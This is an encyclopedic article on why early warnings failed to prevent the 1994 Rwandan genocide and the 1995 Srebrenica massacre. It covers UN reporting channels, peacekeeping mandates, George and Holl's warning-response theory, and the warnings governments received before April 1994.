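# Early warning and the failure to prevent the Rwandan genocide and the Srebrenica massacre

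## What happened in Rwanda in 1994 and at Srebrenica in 1995?

Early warning of mass violence means giving information and analysis about likely violence to someone who could act before it begins. Much of the debate about why it fails concerns two cases from the 1990s. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the country's Tutsi minority. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and murdered some 8,000 men and boys. The United Nations had troops in both places when the killing started. UN officers in Rwanda had warned their headquarters of possible killings, and many people had warned that the UN's plan to keep Srebrenica and other Bosnian towns safe would fail.

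### Rwanda

Most Rwandans are Hutu. Tens of thousands of Tutsi fled abroad during and after the revolution of 1959 to 1962, which ended in independence under Hutu rule. Luc Reydams recounts that the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement dominated by Tutsi raised in exile, invaded from Uganda in October 1990 and began a civil war.

On 4 August 1993 the RPF and the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement, the Arusha Accords. They agreed to form a transitional government, merge their armies and prepare for elections, and they asked for a neutral international force to supervise the process. The Security Council created that force, UNAMIR, on 5 October, and a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, commanded it.

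The parties then missed one date after another for installing the transitional government, and extremists in Habyarimana's party had little interest in sharing power. The party's militia, the Interahamwe, was training and collecting weapons. In January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who suspected a plan to exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali, the capital.

On the evening of 6 April 1994 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land at Kigali, killing him and the president of Burundi. Who shot it down is still disputed. According to the United Nations' 1999 independent inquiry, which drew on UNAMIR's records, the Presidential Guard had its first roadblock up by 21.18, less than an hour after the crash. The next morning Rwandan soldiers killed the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu from the opposition, along with ten Belgian peacekeepers whom UNAMIR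 had sent to guard her. Other units went from house to house killing opposition politicians, and the massacre of Tutsi spread from Kigali to the countryside.

Belgium pulled out its contingent, the best equipped in the force. On 21 April the Security Council voted to cut UNAMIR to about 270 people. It reversed itself on 17 May and authorised an expansion to 5,500, but by 25 July only 550 troops were in place. France led a separate operation in the south-west from late June. The RPF, meanwhile, had resumed the war, and by 18 July it held the whole country outside the French zone. A new government took office the next day. The international tribunal that tried the organisers ruled that the mass killing of Tutsi was genocide.

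### How many people died in Rwanda

The best-known figure is the inquiry's "approximately 800,000". A UN expert had already reached the same number, but *Numbers*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's history of the genocide, explains that he was estimating deaths from all causes between April and July 1994.

Most scholars estimate the death toll by subtracting the number of Tutsi still alive in July from the number living in Rwanda just before the genocide. Both numbers are uncertain.

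The 1991 census recorded 597,459 Tutsi, 8.4 per cent of the population. Critics suspect that Habyarimana's government lowered the number to justify quotas on Tutsi in schools and public jobs, and some Tutsi certainly registered as Hutu to escape discrimination. Local officials, who knew families personally, kept their own registers, which can be used to check the census. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, found a Tutsi share of 10.6 per cent in registers from 1987. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, found that the census undercounted Tutsi by about 14 per cent in one northern prefecture. It also undercounted the Twa, a small and marginalised group whom the government had no obvious motive to hide, so he suspected that individuals had misreported their own ethnicity.

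The number of survivors is no more certain. The oldest figure, 150,000, combines a headcount of 105,000 in refugee camps with two rough guesses about people elsewhere. Rwanda's statistics institute counted 309,000 in 2006, but its broad definition included people hunted for their ideology as well as their ethnicity, and went back to 1990.

| Estimate | Tutsi in Rwanda before the killing | Survivors | Tutsi killed |
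|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Davenport and Allan Stam | 506,000 | 130,000–300,000 | 206,000–376,000 |
| Human Rights Watch | 657,000 | 150,000 | 507,000 |
| McDoom | about 800,000 | 278,000–309,000 | 491,000–522,000 |
| Verpoorten | about 812,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 562,000–662,000 |
| Gérard Prunier | 12% of the population | 130,000 | 800,000–850,000 |
| Rwandan government | 1.3 million (implied) | 309,000 | about 1,006,000 |

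Human Rights Watch and McDoom give similar death tolls for the Tutsi, but partly by coincidence, because McDoom estimates some 140,000 more Tutsi before the genocide and about as many more survivors. McDoom and Verpoorten nearly agree on the starting population, and their death tolls differ because they trust the later survivor counts to different degrees.

The lowest and highest estimates in the table are harder to defend. Davenport and Stam, two American political scientists, projected the Tutsi population forward from a 1952 colonial census and subtracted refugees. Their method gives fewer Tutsi in 1994 than the 1991 census counted, and that census was itself too low. The government's toll comes from its own count of victims in 2000. McDoom points out that it would require Tutsi to have made up 17.8 per cent of the population in 1994, slightly more than in colonial times, despite the Tutsi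 exodus around independence. The most defensible range seems to be roughly 500,000 to 660,000 Tutsi dead, or about two thirds to three quarters or more of all Tutsi in the country.

The table leaves out Hutu deaths. Extremists murdered Hutu opponents, and the RPF killed civilians as it advanced. Robert Gersony, a UN consultant who investigated in 1994, estimated that the RPF killed between 25,000 and 45,000 people from April to August. Human Rights Watch thinks his figure probably includes some people who died in combat, while McDoom treats it as a minimum because Gersony reached only 41 of Rwanda's 145 communes.

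### Srebrenica

Yugoslavia began to break apart in 1991. Bosnia and Herzegovina declared independence in 1992, and war broke out between the mainly Muslim government, Bosnian Croat forces and Serbian-backed Bosnian Serb forces. Bosnian Serb troops overran much of the east and drove out the Muslim population. Srebrenica, crowded with refugees, held out as an enclave inside Serb-held territory.

On 16 April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area, which all sides should keep free from armed attack. It was the first of several safe areas, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). The Netherlands agreed that year to send troops. *Srebrenica*, a history by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation, says they were there from February 1994. Their battalion, Dutchbat, was part of UNPROFOR, the UN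 peacekeeping force in Bosnia.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces under General Ratko Mladić attacked the enclave. The Dutch called for air support but received very little, and the town fell on 11 July. Mladić's troops separated out the men and older boys and sent the women and children out of the enclave. Over the following days they shot thousands of the men and boys and buried them in mass graves. According to the same United Nations report, international officials were still trying to negotiate access to the men and boys while this was happening.

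The death toll at Srebrenica is far less uncertain than Rwanda's. In May 2024, the UN General Assembly put it at no fewer than 8,372 when it created an annual day of remembrance for the genocide. The vote was 84 to 19, with 68 abstentions, according to *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (Global Issues, 2024).

### From the field to the Security Council

A UN mission of this kind has a military force commander and a more senior civilian head, the Secretary-General's special representative. In Rwanda these were Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, a former foreign minister of Cameroon. Both sent coded cables to New York, as well as daily and weekly situation reports to Kofi Annan, then head of the Department of Peacekeeping Operations (DPKO). The National Security Archive (2014) has published many of the situation reports, which are mostly about trucks,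 radios and flak jackets that had not arrived.

DPKO was part of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, handled Rwanda day to day and often signed the replies that went out under Annan's name. The sender of a cable could address it to Annan, the political affairs department or the Secretary-General's military adviser, and could restrict who else saw it. The office of the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, routinely received copies of all cables, but which ones he read himself depended on his staff.

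The next step was the Security Council, whose fifteen member states decide a mission's tasks and size. Boutros-Ghali rarely attended its private consultations. He sent an envoy, Chinmaya Gharekhan, who often briefed the members from notes that the departments had written. Officials from those departments were normally not in the room, so the people who read the cables had little direct contact with the ambassadors who would vote on the mission. Rwanda took a seat on the Council in January 1994, so anything the Secretariat told the whole Council about Habyarimana's government also reached that government's ambassador. Secretariat officials later told the UN inquiry that this affected what they felt able to share.

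UNAMIR also briefed the Belgian, French and American ambassadors in Kigali, who could report straight to their capitals. Governments mattered because the UN has no army and relies on troops that member states lend and can take back, as Belgium did in April 1994.

### Monitoring and enforcement

A mission's response to a warning is limited by its mandate, the tasks and powers that the Council gives it. Chapter VI of the UN Charter concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VII concerns threats to the peace and allows the Council to use coercion, including military force. Peacekeeping historically rested on Chapter VI, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*. In practice, lightly armed troops deployed with the consent of both sides, monitored an agreement and fired only in self-defence.

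UNAMIR was a mission of this type. The Arusha Accords had asked for a force with a much broader role, which would guarantee security throughout the country, track down arms caches and help neutralise armed gangs. Boutros-Ghali proposed a narrower role that still included helping to recover weapons. The Council removed that task and told UNAMIR to contribute to security in Kigali within a weapons-free area "established by the parties". The United States had pressed for those words, and officials would argue over them within months. On the morning of 7 April, with the prime minister in hiding, Riza confirmed to Dallaire that his troops were not to fire until fired upon.

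By contrast, the French operation that arrived in June had authority under Chapter VII. For some weeks, two forces authorized by the Security Council operated in Rwanda with very different powers.

According to UN Peacekeeping, the Security Council may invoke Chapter VII to state its political resolve as well as to provide a legal basis for a mission. The Council invoked it when it declared Srebrenica a safe area, but the soldiers sent there were peacekeepers and were armed as such.

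### The effect of Somalia

The Council had tried enforcement in Somalia. Somali fighters killed Pakistani peacekeepers in Mogadishu in June 1993, and American soldiers died in a battle there at the start of October. The Council voted to create UNAMIR a couple of days later.

The UN was planning a small force for Rwanda before the American deaths in Somalia, so those deaths cannot explain all of UNAMIR's small size and caution. Dallaire's reconnaissance team had estimated in August that the mission needed 4,500 troops. The Secretariat reasonably doubted that the Council would agree, since the United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100 and France thought 1,000 enough. On 24 September, Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548. Money and troop numbers were already a problem. The UN had about 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, and by the following March its members owed more than $1 billion in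 unpaid peacekeeping dues.

The clearer effect of Somalia was a reduced willingness to take risks. In May 1994, President Clinton issued a directive, PDD 25, that set strict conditions on American support for UN peacekeeping. The United Nations inquiry found that the deaths in Somalia had also made Secretariat officials more cautious about the risks a mission could take and about how they interpreted its mandate. Somalia came up openly in April 1994, when the Council discussed whether to reinforce UNAMIR or shrink it. According to the Secretariat's notes, Britain called reinforcement unfeasible because Somalia had shown how quickly conditions on the ground could turn dangerous.

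## What is the warning-response problem?

Governments and international organisations often have warning of a disaster but fail to act in time, or act in a way that does not fit the danger. Political scientists call this the warning-response problem, and a single instance of it a warning-response gap. The standard account is George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. Alexander George was a Stanford political scientist who had studied deterrence and international crises for decades, and Jane Holl was the commission's executive director.

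Specialists disagreed about what preventive diplomacy covers and which policies work, but they all thought it could not succeed without early warning. Much of the research therefore aimed to produce better warnings. George and Holl were more interested in what happens after a warning arrives.

### Origins in the study of surprise attack

The idea comes from military history. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American intelligence held many signs of a Japanese attack before December 1941, but analysts could not pick them out from the irrelevant and contradictory reports around them. She called the useful signs "signals" and the rest "noise". The economist Thomas Schelling, in a foreword excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government.

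Noise could not explain every case. Betts (1982) writes in *Surprise Attack* that Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo accordingly distinguished inadequate warning from inadequate response to warning. By the end of the 1970s scholars had written a great deal about individual attacks and, according to *The study of surprise attacks*, much less about the theory of surprise attack.

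George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American foreign policy*, studied American crises from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis and devoted a chapter to what they called response theory. George returned to the subject in a 1979 essay, "Warning and Response". A book on surprise attack had already appeared under the title *Warning and response* (1978). It is not clear who first used the term "warning-response problem", though later writers usually cite George and Holl.

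The kind of violence at issue changed between 1974 and 1997. A government that expects an invasion has its own survival at stake, whereas the governments warned about Rwanda faced no danger to their citizens, apart from some expatriates and peacekeepers. If leaders can disregard warnings of an attack on their own countries, they can be expected to disregard warnings about strangers more often.

### Signals, expectations and costs

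George and Holl drew on psychological research on perception for three factors that affect whether an observer detects a signal: how strong the signal is compared with the noise, what the observer expects, and what the observer stands to gain or lose by recognising it. They illustrated these with the Korean War.

North Korea's invasion of the South on 25 June 1950 surprised the American government, although there had been signals. American intelligence knew of a military build-up north of the border, and in March an agent had reported that the invasion would come in June. But there was also a lot of noise. The two Koreas had fought repeated border clashes in 1949, earlier reports of an imminent invasion had proved wrong, and American officials were also watching Berlin, Iran, Taiwan and Indochina.

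Officials' expectations led them to discount the signals they did notice. They regarded North Korea as a Soviet satellite and assumed that Stalin would order an invasion only if he was ready for a general war, which they thought unlikely. They expected the North to rely on guerrillas and subversion if it tried to take over the South, so they could interpret troops massing at the border as intimidation. People usually demand more evidence for something that contradicts their beliefs than for something that confirms them, so a signal that would alarm a newcomer may not alarm an expert.

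It was also easier for officials to doubt the warning than to believe it. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops in 1949, and its military planners thought Korea had little value in a world war. In January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter he described in the Pacific. If officials had accepted that an invasion was likely, the administration would have had to choose between defending a country it had decided not to defend and losing it to communism a few months after the communist victory in China, for which Republicans were already attacking President Truman. When the invasion came, Truman sent American troops within a week.

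Something similar happened that autumn, when China warned Washington through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American leaders treated this as a bluff. They had already decided to unify Korea by force, and believing the warning would have meant giving that up. Chinese troops entered the war in October.

The difficulty of abandoning a policy is the most important of the three factors, because better intelligence does little to reduce it. More reports, or clearer ones, can help an analyst find a signal in the noise, but they will not make a policy easier to abandon. They have to overcome low receptivity, which is a decision-maker's lack of readiness to notice a warning, believe it and consider acting on it.

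Inconvenience is also the hardest factor to test, because almost any warning is inconvenient to somebody. A historian who looks for a reason why officials did not want to believe a warning will usually find one. Korea is a persuasive example because the evidence of inconvenience is independent of the failure, since the troop withdrawal and Acheson's speech both came before the March report. Claims that officials ignored warnings about Rwanda because they did not want to know need the same kind of support.

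### Why leaders wait

People who work on conflict prevention tend to assume that the sooner governments act, the better. Before the killing starts, the parties have less to avenge and are less committed, so mediation or a small force might be enough. Jentleson (1996), in *Preventive Diplomacy and Ethnic Conflict*, compared this logic to that of preventive medicine.

George and Holl saw that the preference for acting early, when action takes the fewest resources, conflicts with leaders' usual wish to postpone hard choices for as long as they can. The earliest warnings are the least certain, so the case for action is weakest then. By waiting, a leader finds out whether the danger will pass by itself, as it often does, and avoids spending money or risking soldiers on something that has not happened.

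Waiting for conclusive evidence does not solve the problem either. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which examines Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, military plans that depend on an unmistakable warning can have dire consequences.

Simple arithmetic shows how likely violence must be to justify a response. Suppose violence would do harm *L*, and a response costs *C* and has a chance *e* of preventing it. If the probability of violence is *p*, acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*). If the harm is 100 units and a response costs 10 and works half the time, a government should act once it thinks violence is more than 20 per cent likely. If the response costs only 1 unit, the threshold drops to 2 per cent. Such a response will probably work less often, but even if it succeeds only one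 time in ten, the threshold is 10 per cent.

This is the argument for limited responses, which George and Holl recommended when a warning is uncertain. For example, a government can have its embassy and intelligence services watch a country more closely, or compare information with allies. It can draw up contingency plans and check which troops would be available. It can also let people who may be planning violence know that others are watching them. None of these steps requires much confidence that the warning is right.

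Asking for another report takes little effort, but it is also a familiar way to put off a decision, and the officials who ask for it can feel that they have responded. Such small measures are much more useful if someone has decided in advance what finding would trigger the next, more demanding step.

The arithmetic also holds only if leaders give full weight to the harm. In practice, a response endangers their own soldiers and spends their own taxpayers' money, while most of the harm falls on foreigners. A leader who gives foreign deaths a tenth of their full weight will need to think the harm ten times as likely before acting.

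### Reasons for passivity

Leaders may also do nothing about a warning they believe. They may think their country has too little at stake, or be reluctant to respond because they responded to similar warnings that came to nothing. Some see no option that is likely to work. Others fear that the obvious precaution would provoke the attack they were warned about, as Stalin did in 1941. Leaders may also worry that a small commitment will grow into a large one, as many Americans thought had happened in Somalia. Other crises may already have taken up the available attention, money and troops, as they had at the UN by early 1994.

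These reasons call for different remedies. Better evidence might persuade a leader who remembers false alarms, but it won't help one who sees no workable option and needs a plan. Spare troops are no use if the government thinks the country at risk is unimportant. Sometimes inaction is correct because no available measure would work.

"Lack of political will" is a poor explanation on its own. Political will is the willingness of governments to accept the burdens and risks of acting, so saying it was missing may only restate that they did not act. In *Deciding to Prevent Violent Conflict*, Campbell and Meier (2007) regard its absence as a symptom of personal, professional and political pressures on decision-makers, and think an explanation has to identify those pressures.

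### Missed opportunities

To call something a missed opportunity is to claim that someone could have acted at the time and made things better. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight. Jentleson insists that they rest on what people could have known and done then, and George and Holl proposed tests for them.

George and Holl also sorted missed opportunities into types. Besides doing nothing, the most obvious type, governments can respond late, weakly or in a way that makes matters worse, and Rwanda and Srebrenica offer examples of all three. The Security Council cut UNAMIR in April 1994, which left Rwandans with even less protection. The reinforcements it approved in May were the right kind of response, but most arrived after the killing was over. Declaring Srebrenica a safe area was an early but weak response.

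The differences matter because they lead to different lessons. Faster reporting from the field would not have supplied the troops the UN lacked in Rwanda in June 1994, and a quicker Security Council vote would not have strengthened the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica.

Success is hard to identify too. Jentleson points out that calling a case a success implies that violence would probably have broken out otherwise, which nobody can observe. Success may also be temporary, as when a crisis is averted but the same groups are at war a year later. A leader who responds well to a warning may therefore be able to point only to the resources spent, which is one more reason to wait.

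### Is prevention worth attempting?

Preventive diplomacy was fashionable in the early 1990s. Boutros-Ghali devoted a chapter to it in *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), and senior figures in the Clinton administration promised to prevent crises rather than merely manage them. The American political scientist Stephen Stedman thought they were overselling it. In *Alchemy for a New World Order* (1995) he doubted that governments could reliably foresee conflicts, know what to do about them and mobilise support for action.

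Stedman also denied that prevention is neutral. Diplomats who want to resolve a long-standing conflict may have to take sides and coerce a powerful party, while those who only want to keep it from turning violent may have to sacrifice justice to the strong. He wrote that the arms embargo on Bosnia had succeeded if the main American interest was to stop the war from spreading, but had failed if it was to resist Serbian aggression and uphold Bosnian sovereignty. Conflict also drives political change. Thinking of the American civil rights movement and the struggle against apartheid, he argued that "some conflicts must be intensified before they are resolved".

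Finally, he argued that prevention does not spare leaders difficult choices. They still have to define their interests, set priorities and persuade the public, and a government that has not done so will just fail earlier in the crisis.

Jentleson accepted that enthusiasts had oversold preventive diplomacy but thought it a mistake to write it off. He argued that political leaders usually start ethnic wars deliberately, to serve their own ends, and that outsiders can deter leaders who weigh gains against losses by making them expect greater losses. He cited Rwanda, where political and military leaders had promoted the genocide. He disagreed with those who see ethnic wars as eruptions of ancient hatred and so expect outsiders to achieve little.

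Jentleson also defined preventive diplomacy narrowly, as action in the short to medium term when mass violence is imminent. This answers part of Stedman's criticism, since preventing a massacre does not require suppressing a protest movement. It does not answer the point about taking sides, because defending Srebrenica would have meant fighting one party to a war on behalf of a town the other party held.

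George and Holl's account has a similar strength and a similar gap. Low-cost responses address some of Stedman's doubts about foresight because a government can adopt them without being sure what will happen. They give it more time and information, but a government that does not know what outcome it wants will not learn that from an early warning.

### Warning as persuasion

In George and Holl's account of Korea, officials either recognise the warnings they receive or do not. Meyer, Otto and colleagues, in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), thought that this account left out the people who give the warnings. According to Meyer's summary of the article, researchers had concentrated on better prediction and neglected the conditions under which policymakers notice a warning, accept it, prioritise it and respond. He and his co-authors proposed treating warning as an attempt to persuade.

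A warning is a claim that one person makes to another, whereas a sign, such as a troop build-up, exists whether or not anyone remarks on it. A warning can fail because the listener distrusts the speaker, because it arrives at a bad moment or because it does not make clear what the speaker wants done. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) criticises scholars for putting too much weight on political will and treating the warning itself as unproblematic. *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020), published on the German peace and security blog PeaceLab, applies the same point to the coronavirus, arguing that expert warners also need to do better and that decision-makers do not deserve all the blame. Meyer, De Franco and Otto later wrote a book about persuasion.

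Professionals still have not settled on a definition of "warning". Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the American National Intelligence University, recommended defining it in three ways, as a mission, a communication and a mindset. Many historical arguments about whether a government "had warning" seem to depend on whether the word means signs in a file or a message someone sent.

Persuasion fits well with George and Holl's idea of receptivity, and it can help explain why the same official might believe one warning and dismiss another with the same content. Receptivity can't explain this because it describes only the listener. But skilful warning has limits. Reopening American policy on Korea in the spring of 1950 would have been politically damaging however well the warnings were worded. Emphasis on the warner's technique can also shift blame from people who had power to people who had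 only information.

Convincing one official may not be enough. Campbell and Meier, who studied decision-making at the UN, think the gap between warning and response is mainly structural. In a crisis, diplomats rely on their own contacts and foreign ministries, and seldom use the UN's formal early warning systems. Those systems also tend to turn a political problem into a technical one, which is easier for a bureaucracy to handle. Sceptical officials drive academics to build more sophisticated models, which officials trust even less because they cannot see how the models work.

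Campbell and Meier nevertheless think an alert must come with a record of accuracy to compel action. Their example is an alert stating that conflict broke out within a year in 88 per cent of similar past situations. A reluctant bureaucracy may need that much certainty before it acts, but a government needs far less to take a cheap precaution. Alerts would probably do more good if each came with a short list of affordable steps. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response*, however, early warning systems seldom connect to a set of actions designed to prevent conflict.

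Casey Barrs, who worked on how civilians protect themselves, made a different criticism of Meyer's group, that they still assumed the point of warning is to get officials or organisations to prevent a conflict. Barrs wanted warnings to reach the people in danger as well, so that they could move their families, hide food or negotiate with armed men. Villagers suffer directly if they ignore a warning, so they should be more receptive than a distant government. Barrs conceded that persuading them to prepare is also difficult, and that helping them can have lethal unintended consequences.

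### Over-reaction

Governments did too little in Rwanda and Srebrenica. People who work backwards from a massacre generally find that somebody gave warning and conclude that leaders should have listened, but they leave out the warnings that proved wrong. Leaders at the time had to deal with both kinds without knowing which was which. People who know how events turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable they were.

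Meyer and his co-authors thought that hindsight bias had distorted many judgements about prevention, and that critics of inaction had paid too little attention to the drawbacks of acting. An intervention can replace one risk with another, as when outside troops stop a massacre but become a party to the war. It uses soldiers and money that might have saved more people elsewhere. It can also create moral hazard, because a weak rebel group that expects foreign rescue may take risks that provoke the violence outsiders hope to prevent.

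Acting on a false warning can be disastrous. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after warning that it had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. Their leaders were, if anything, too receptive to the warnings, because the warnings supported a policy they already favoured.

George and Holl's factors can explain Iraq as easily as Korea. Expectations and rewards can make an observer see a signal that is not there or miss one that is. Psychologists describe this as a choice of threshold. An observer who demands less evidence will miss fewer real signals but raise more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors, so making observers more receptive to all warnings would not solve the problem.

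A list of missed opportunities, however, includes only failures to respond to real dangers. To judge whether governments respond too little in general, researchers would also have to count responses to false warnings and weigh the harm done by each kind of error. George and Holl did not attempt that. This objection applies less to their recommendation of responses that use few resources than to their list, because a government that has only sent an envoy or drafted a plan loses little if the warning turns out to be false. But officials who have repeatedly responded to false warnings may be less receptive to the next one.

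## What warnings of mass killing reached governments and the UN before April 1994?

Diplomats, intelligence analysts, human rights investigators and UN officers warned of mass killing in Rwanda, some of them years in advance. The best-known warning is Dallaire's January cable about the informant, but governments had received several others by then. Some of those who gave warnings expected the civil war to resume, others expected massacres of Tutsi civilians, and a few raised the possibility of genocide.

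Much of the evidence comes from *Early Warning and Conflict Management* (1996), a study of the international response that Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke wrote for a group of donor governments and aid agencies. They interviewed officials on three continents and obtained some documents for their exclusive use. *Warnings of Catastrophe* (Dobbs, 2014) later brought together French, American, Belgian and UN documents from the years before the genocide.

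### From the invasion to the peace talks

One of the earliest warnings came on 24 October 1990, about three weeks after the RPF invaded, when the French ambassador in Kigali, Georges Martres, and his military attaché, René Galinié, cabled the foreign ministry in Paris. They wrote that the Hutu majority would react violently to any attempt to restore the kind of Tutsi-dominated regime that had existed before colonial rule. They warned that this could lead to the "physical elimination" of the Tutsi inside Rwanda, whom they estimated at 500,000 to 700,000 people.

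Dobbs notes that Martres often expressed opinions close to Habyarimana's. Since the prediction depended on the RPF gaining power, officials in Paris could take it as a reason to help Habyarimana keep the RPF out. France had already sent troops to Kigali, and it then trained and helped arm a Rwandan army that grew to at least 30,000 men by mid-1993. French diplomats also encouraged the two sides to negotiate. Neither policy dealt with the danger that the government's own supporters would do the killing.

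In July 1991, French intelligence officers described an inner circle of the Rwandan president's in-laws and associates who wanted to keep power and would resist any settlement imposed on them. According to Adelman and Suhrke, this analysis reached other donor governments.

Massacres of Tutsi had begun before April 1994. Adelman and Suhrke listed them alongside the main events of the war and of the peace talks, which opened in Arusha, Tanzania, in July 1992.

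| War and politics | Killings of Tutsi |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1990: the RPF invades | October 1990: about 300 in Kibilira |
| January 1991: the RPF raids a prison in Ruhengeri | Late January to early February 1991: hundreds in the north-west |
| 14 March 1992: Habyarimana agrees to a coalition government and peace talks | Mid-March 1992: between 60 and 300 in Bugesera |
| 10–17 August 1992: first round of talks at Arusha | 15–17 August 1992: about 300 in Kibuye |
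| 10 January 1993: agreement on sharing power | 20–26 January 1993: about 300 in Gisenyi |

The killings of 1990 and 1991 followed RPF attacks, but the later ones came when Habyarimana was making concessions. Several diplomats in Kigali noticed the connection at the time. Some thought the massacres were a bargaining tactic, while others thought they were meant to wreck the talks.

Rick Ehrenreich, of the US State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that Hutu chauvinists might be tempted to play the "genocide card" if Tutsi-led exiles threatened them militarily. His phrase implies that leaders might choose genocide as a strategy, rather than that old hatreds might lead to violence. But he was describing one possible outcome, in a regular survey of African trends that the department sent to all its African posts on 23 September 1992. American ambassadors in Kigali continued to treat democratic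 reform as the remedy for human rights abuses.

Two days before that survey went out, a commission of senior Rwandan officers had produced a paper that defined the enemy to include Tutsi who supported the RPF, at home or abroad, people in mixed marriages, and Hutu who opposed the hardliners. Someone leaked the paper to diplomats in Kigali. At Arusha, during the power-sharing talks, Colonel Théoneste Bagosora predicted "an apocalypse". Many people already believed he was behind the death squads.

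### The human rights investigations of 1993

In January 1993 a commission of foreign human rights organisations visited Rwanda at the invitation of local groups. It blamed widespread abuses on the security forces, government officials and supporters of extremist Hutu parties, according to Amnesty International (1994). The government denied that its officials had carried out extrajudicial executions.

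The commission estimated that about 2,000 people were murdered between 1990 and 1992. Its members used the word "genocide" when they briefed reporters, but left it out of their findings in March because they feared seeming hysterical. They wrote that most victims had died solely because they were Tutsi, but that there might be too few deaths to establish genocide. But the 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide by an intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part" and sets no minimum number of deaths.

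Belgium recalled its ambassador for consultations and told the Rwandan ambassador in Brussels that it would reconsider its economic and military aid. Habyarimana made conciliatory statements, and the aid continued. The UN's humanitarian department was preparing an appeal for aid to Rwanda that month, and its officials discussed how to handle the human rights question. They decided to hand out copies of the commission's report before the meeting.

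Bacre Waly Ndiaye, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had declined on procedural grounds to join the commission, but he was worried enough to visit Rwanda in April. *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Ndiaye, 1993) supported the substance of the commission's allegations, including official involvement in the massacres. Adelman and Suhrke give his count of civilian deaths as at least 2,000, while Amnesty International gives it as at least 2,300.

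Ndiaye also asked whether the killings were genocide. He declined to pass final judgement, but wrote that the attackers had targeted Tutsi in the overwhelming majority of cases, solely because of their ethnicity, and that the Genocide Convention would apply. The discussion took up four of his 86 paragraphs. Elsewhere he described ethnic massacres in Rwanda as periodic and unpunished. A Western diplomat in Kigali, himself nearly a victim of Hutu extremists, told Adelman and Suhrke that the report had hardly prepared him for the slaughter to come. He and others had read it as a technical legal analysis.

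Ndiaye's report, published on 11 August 1993, a week after the parties signed the Arusha Accords, recommended steps to prevent further massacres. The UN Commission on Human Rights, made up of member states, considered it only in early 1994 and treated it as routine. The UN inquiry concluded that key figures in the UN system had largely ignored it. Eight days after the report's publication, Dallaire's reconnaissance team began planning the mission that became UNAMIR, which deployed without a human rights unit.

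### Warnings in the last months

In October 1993 assassins killed the newly elected Hutu president of neighbouring Burundi, and an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 people died in the massacres that followed. Tutsi dominated Burundi's army, and the army's part in killing Hutu made Rwandan extremists' warnings about Tutsi soldiers more believable, just as the RPF was about to take half the command posts in a merged Rwandan army.

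In early December James Jonah, a UN under-secretary-general for political affairs, told Habyarimana at Boutros-Ghali's request that the UN had information about plans to kill members of the opposition and would not stand for it. Jonah did not know where the information came from. Habyarimana denied it, and Jonah reported the denial in New York. Booh-Booh, who reached Kigali in late November, soon reported to Boutros-Ghali that a ruthless and centrally directed "Third Force" was trying to subvert the peace process.

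UNAMIR was also recording killings. About 60 people died in violent incidents in November and December 1993. On 6 January 1994, Dallaire sent New York a cable about the November massacres. Alison Des Forges, who wrote Human Rights Watch's history of the genocide, cites it among the early warnings, according to the National Security Archive. The cable described past killings, so it served as a warning only if its readers in New York concluded that more would follow. They were also receiving daily complaints about missing vehicles and radios.

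The CIA seems to have made the most accurate forecast of the death toll. In January 1994 its analysts prepared a worst-case projection for Rwanda, with scenarios in which about half a million people died. The paper did not circulate widely or reach senior officials, and its readers did not take it seriously because nobody on the ground had confirmed it. Adelman and Suhrke describe it only briefly and do not say how likely the analysts thought such an outcome was. Because it was a worst-case projection, the figure does not prove that the CIA expected half a million deaths.

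### The Belgian démarche

Belgium had more troops at risk than any other Western country, and it had its own sources of information. Colonel Luc Marchal, the Belgian commander of UNAMIR's Kigali sector, had a small intelligence unit that Belgium paid for after the Secretariat declined to. In early 1994 the unit reported secret arms caches and plans by leaders of Habyarimana's party to harass and isolate the Belgian peacekeepers. Its reports went to the UN and to military headquarters outside Brussels.

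Willy Claes, the Belgian foreign minister, wrote to Boutros-Ghali in February that UNAMIR might be unable to fulfil its mission without greater authority. He warned that continued political stalemate could end in "an irreversible explosion of violence". The UN's published collection of documents dates his letter to 14 March, but Booh-Booh and Annan were already corresponding about it on 14 February. The inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat or other interested governments had seriously considered the proposal.

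Claes then went to Kigali. His visit coincided with the murders of Félicien Gatabazi, a minister and opposition leader, and Martin Bucyana, the president of the extremist party CDR. The CDR organised a four-day rampage in the capital, and militiamen killed dozens of people.

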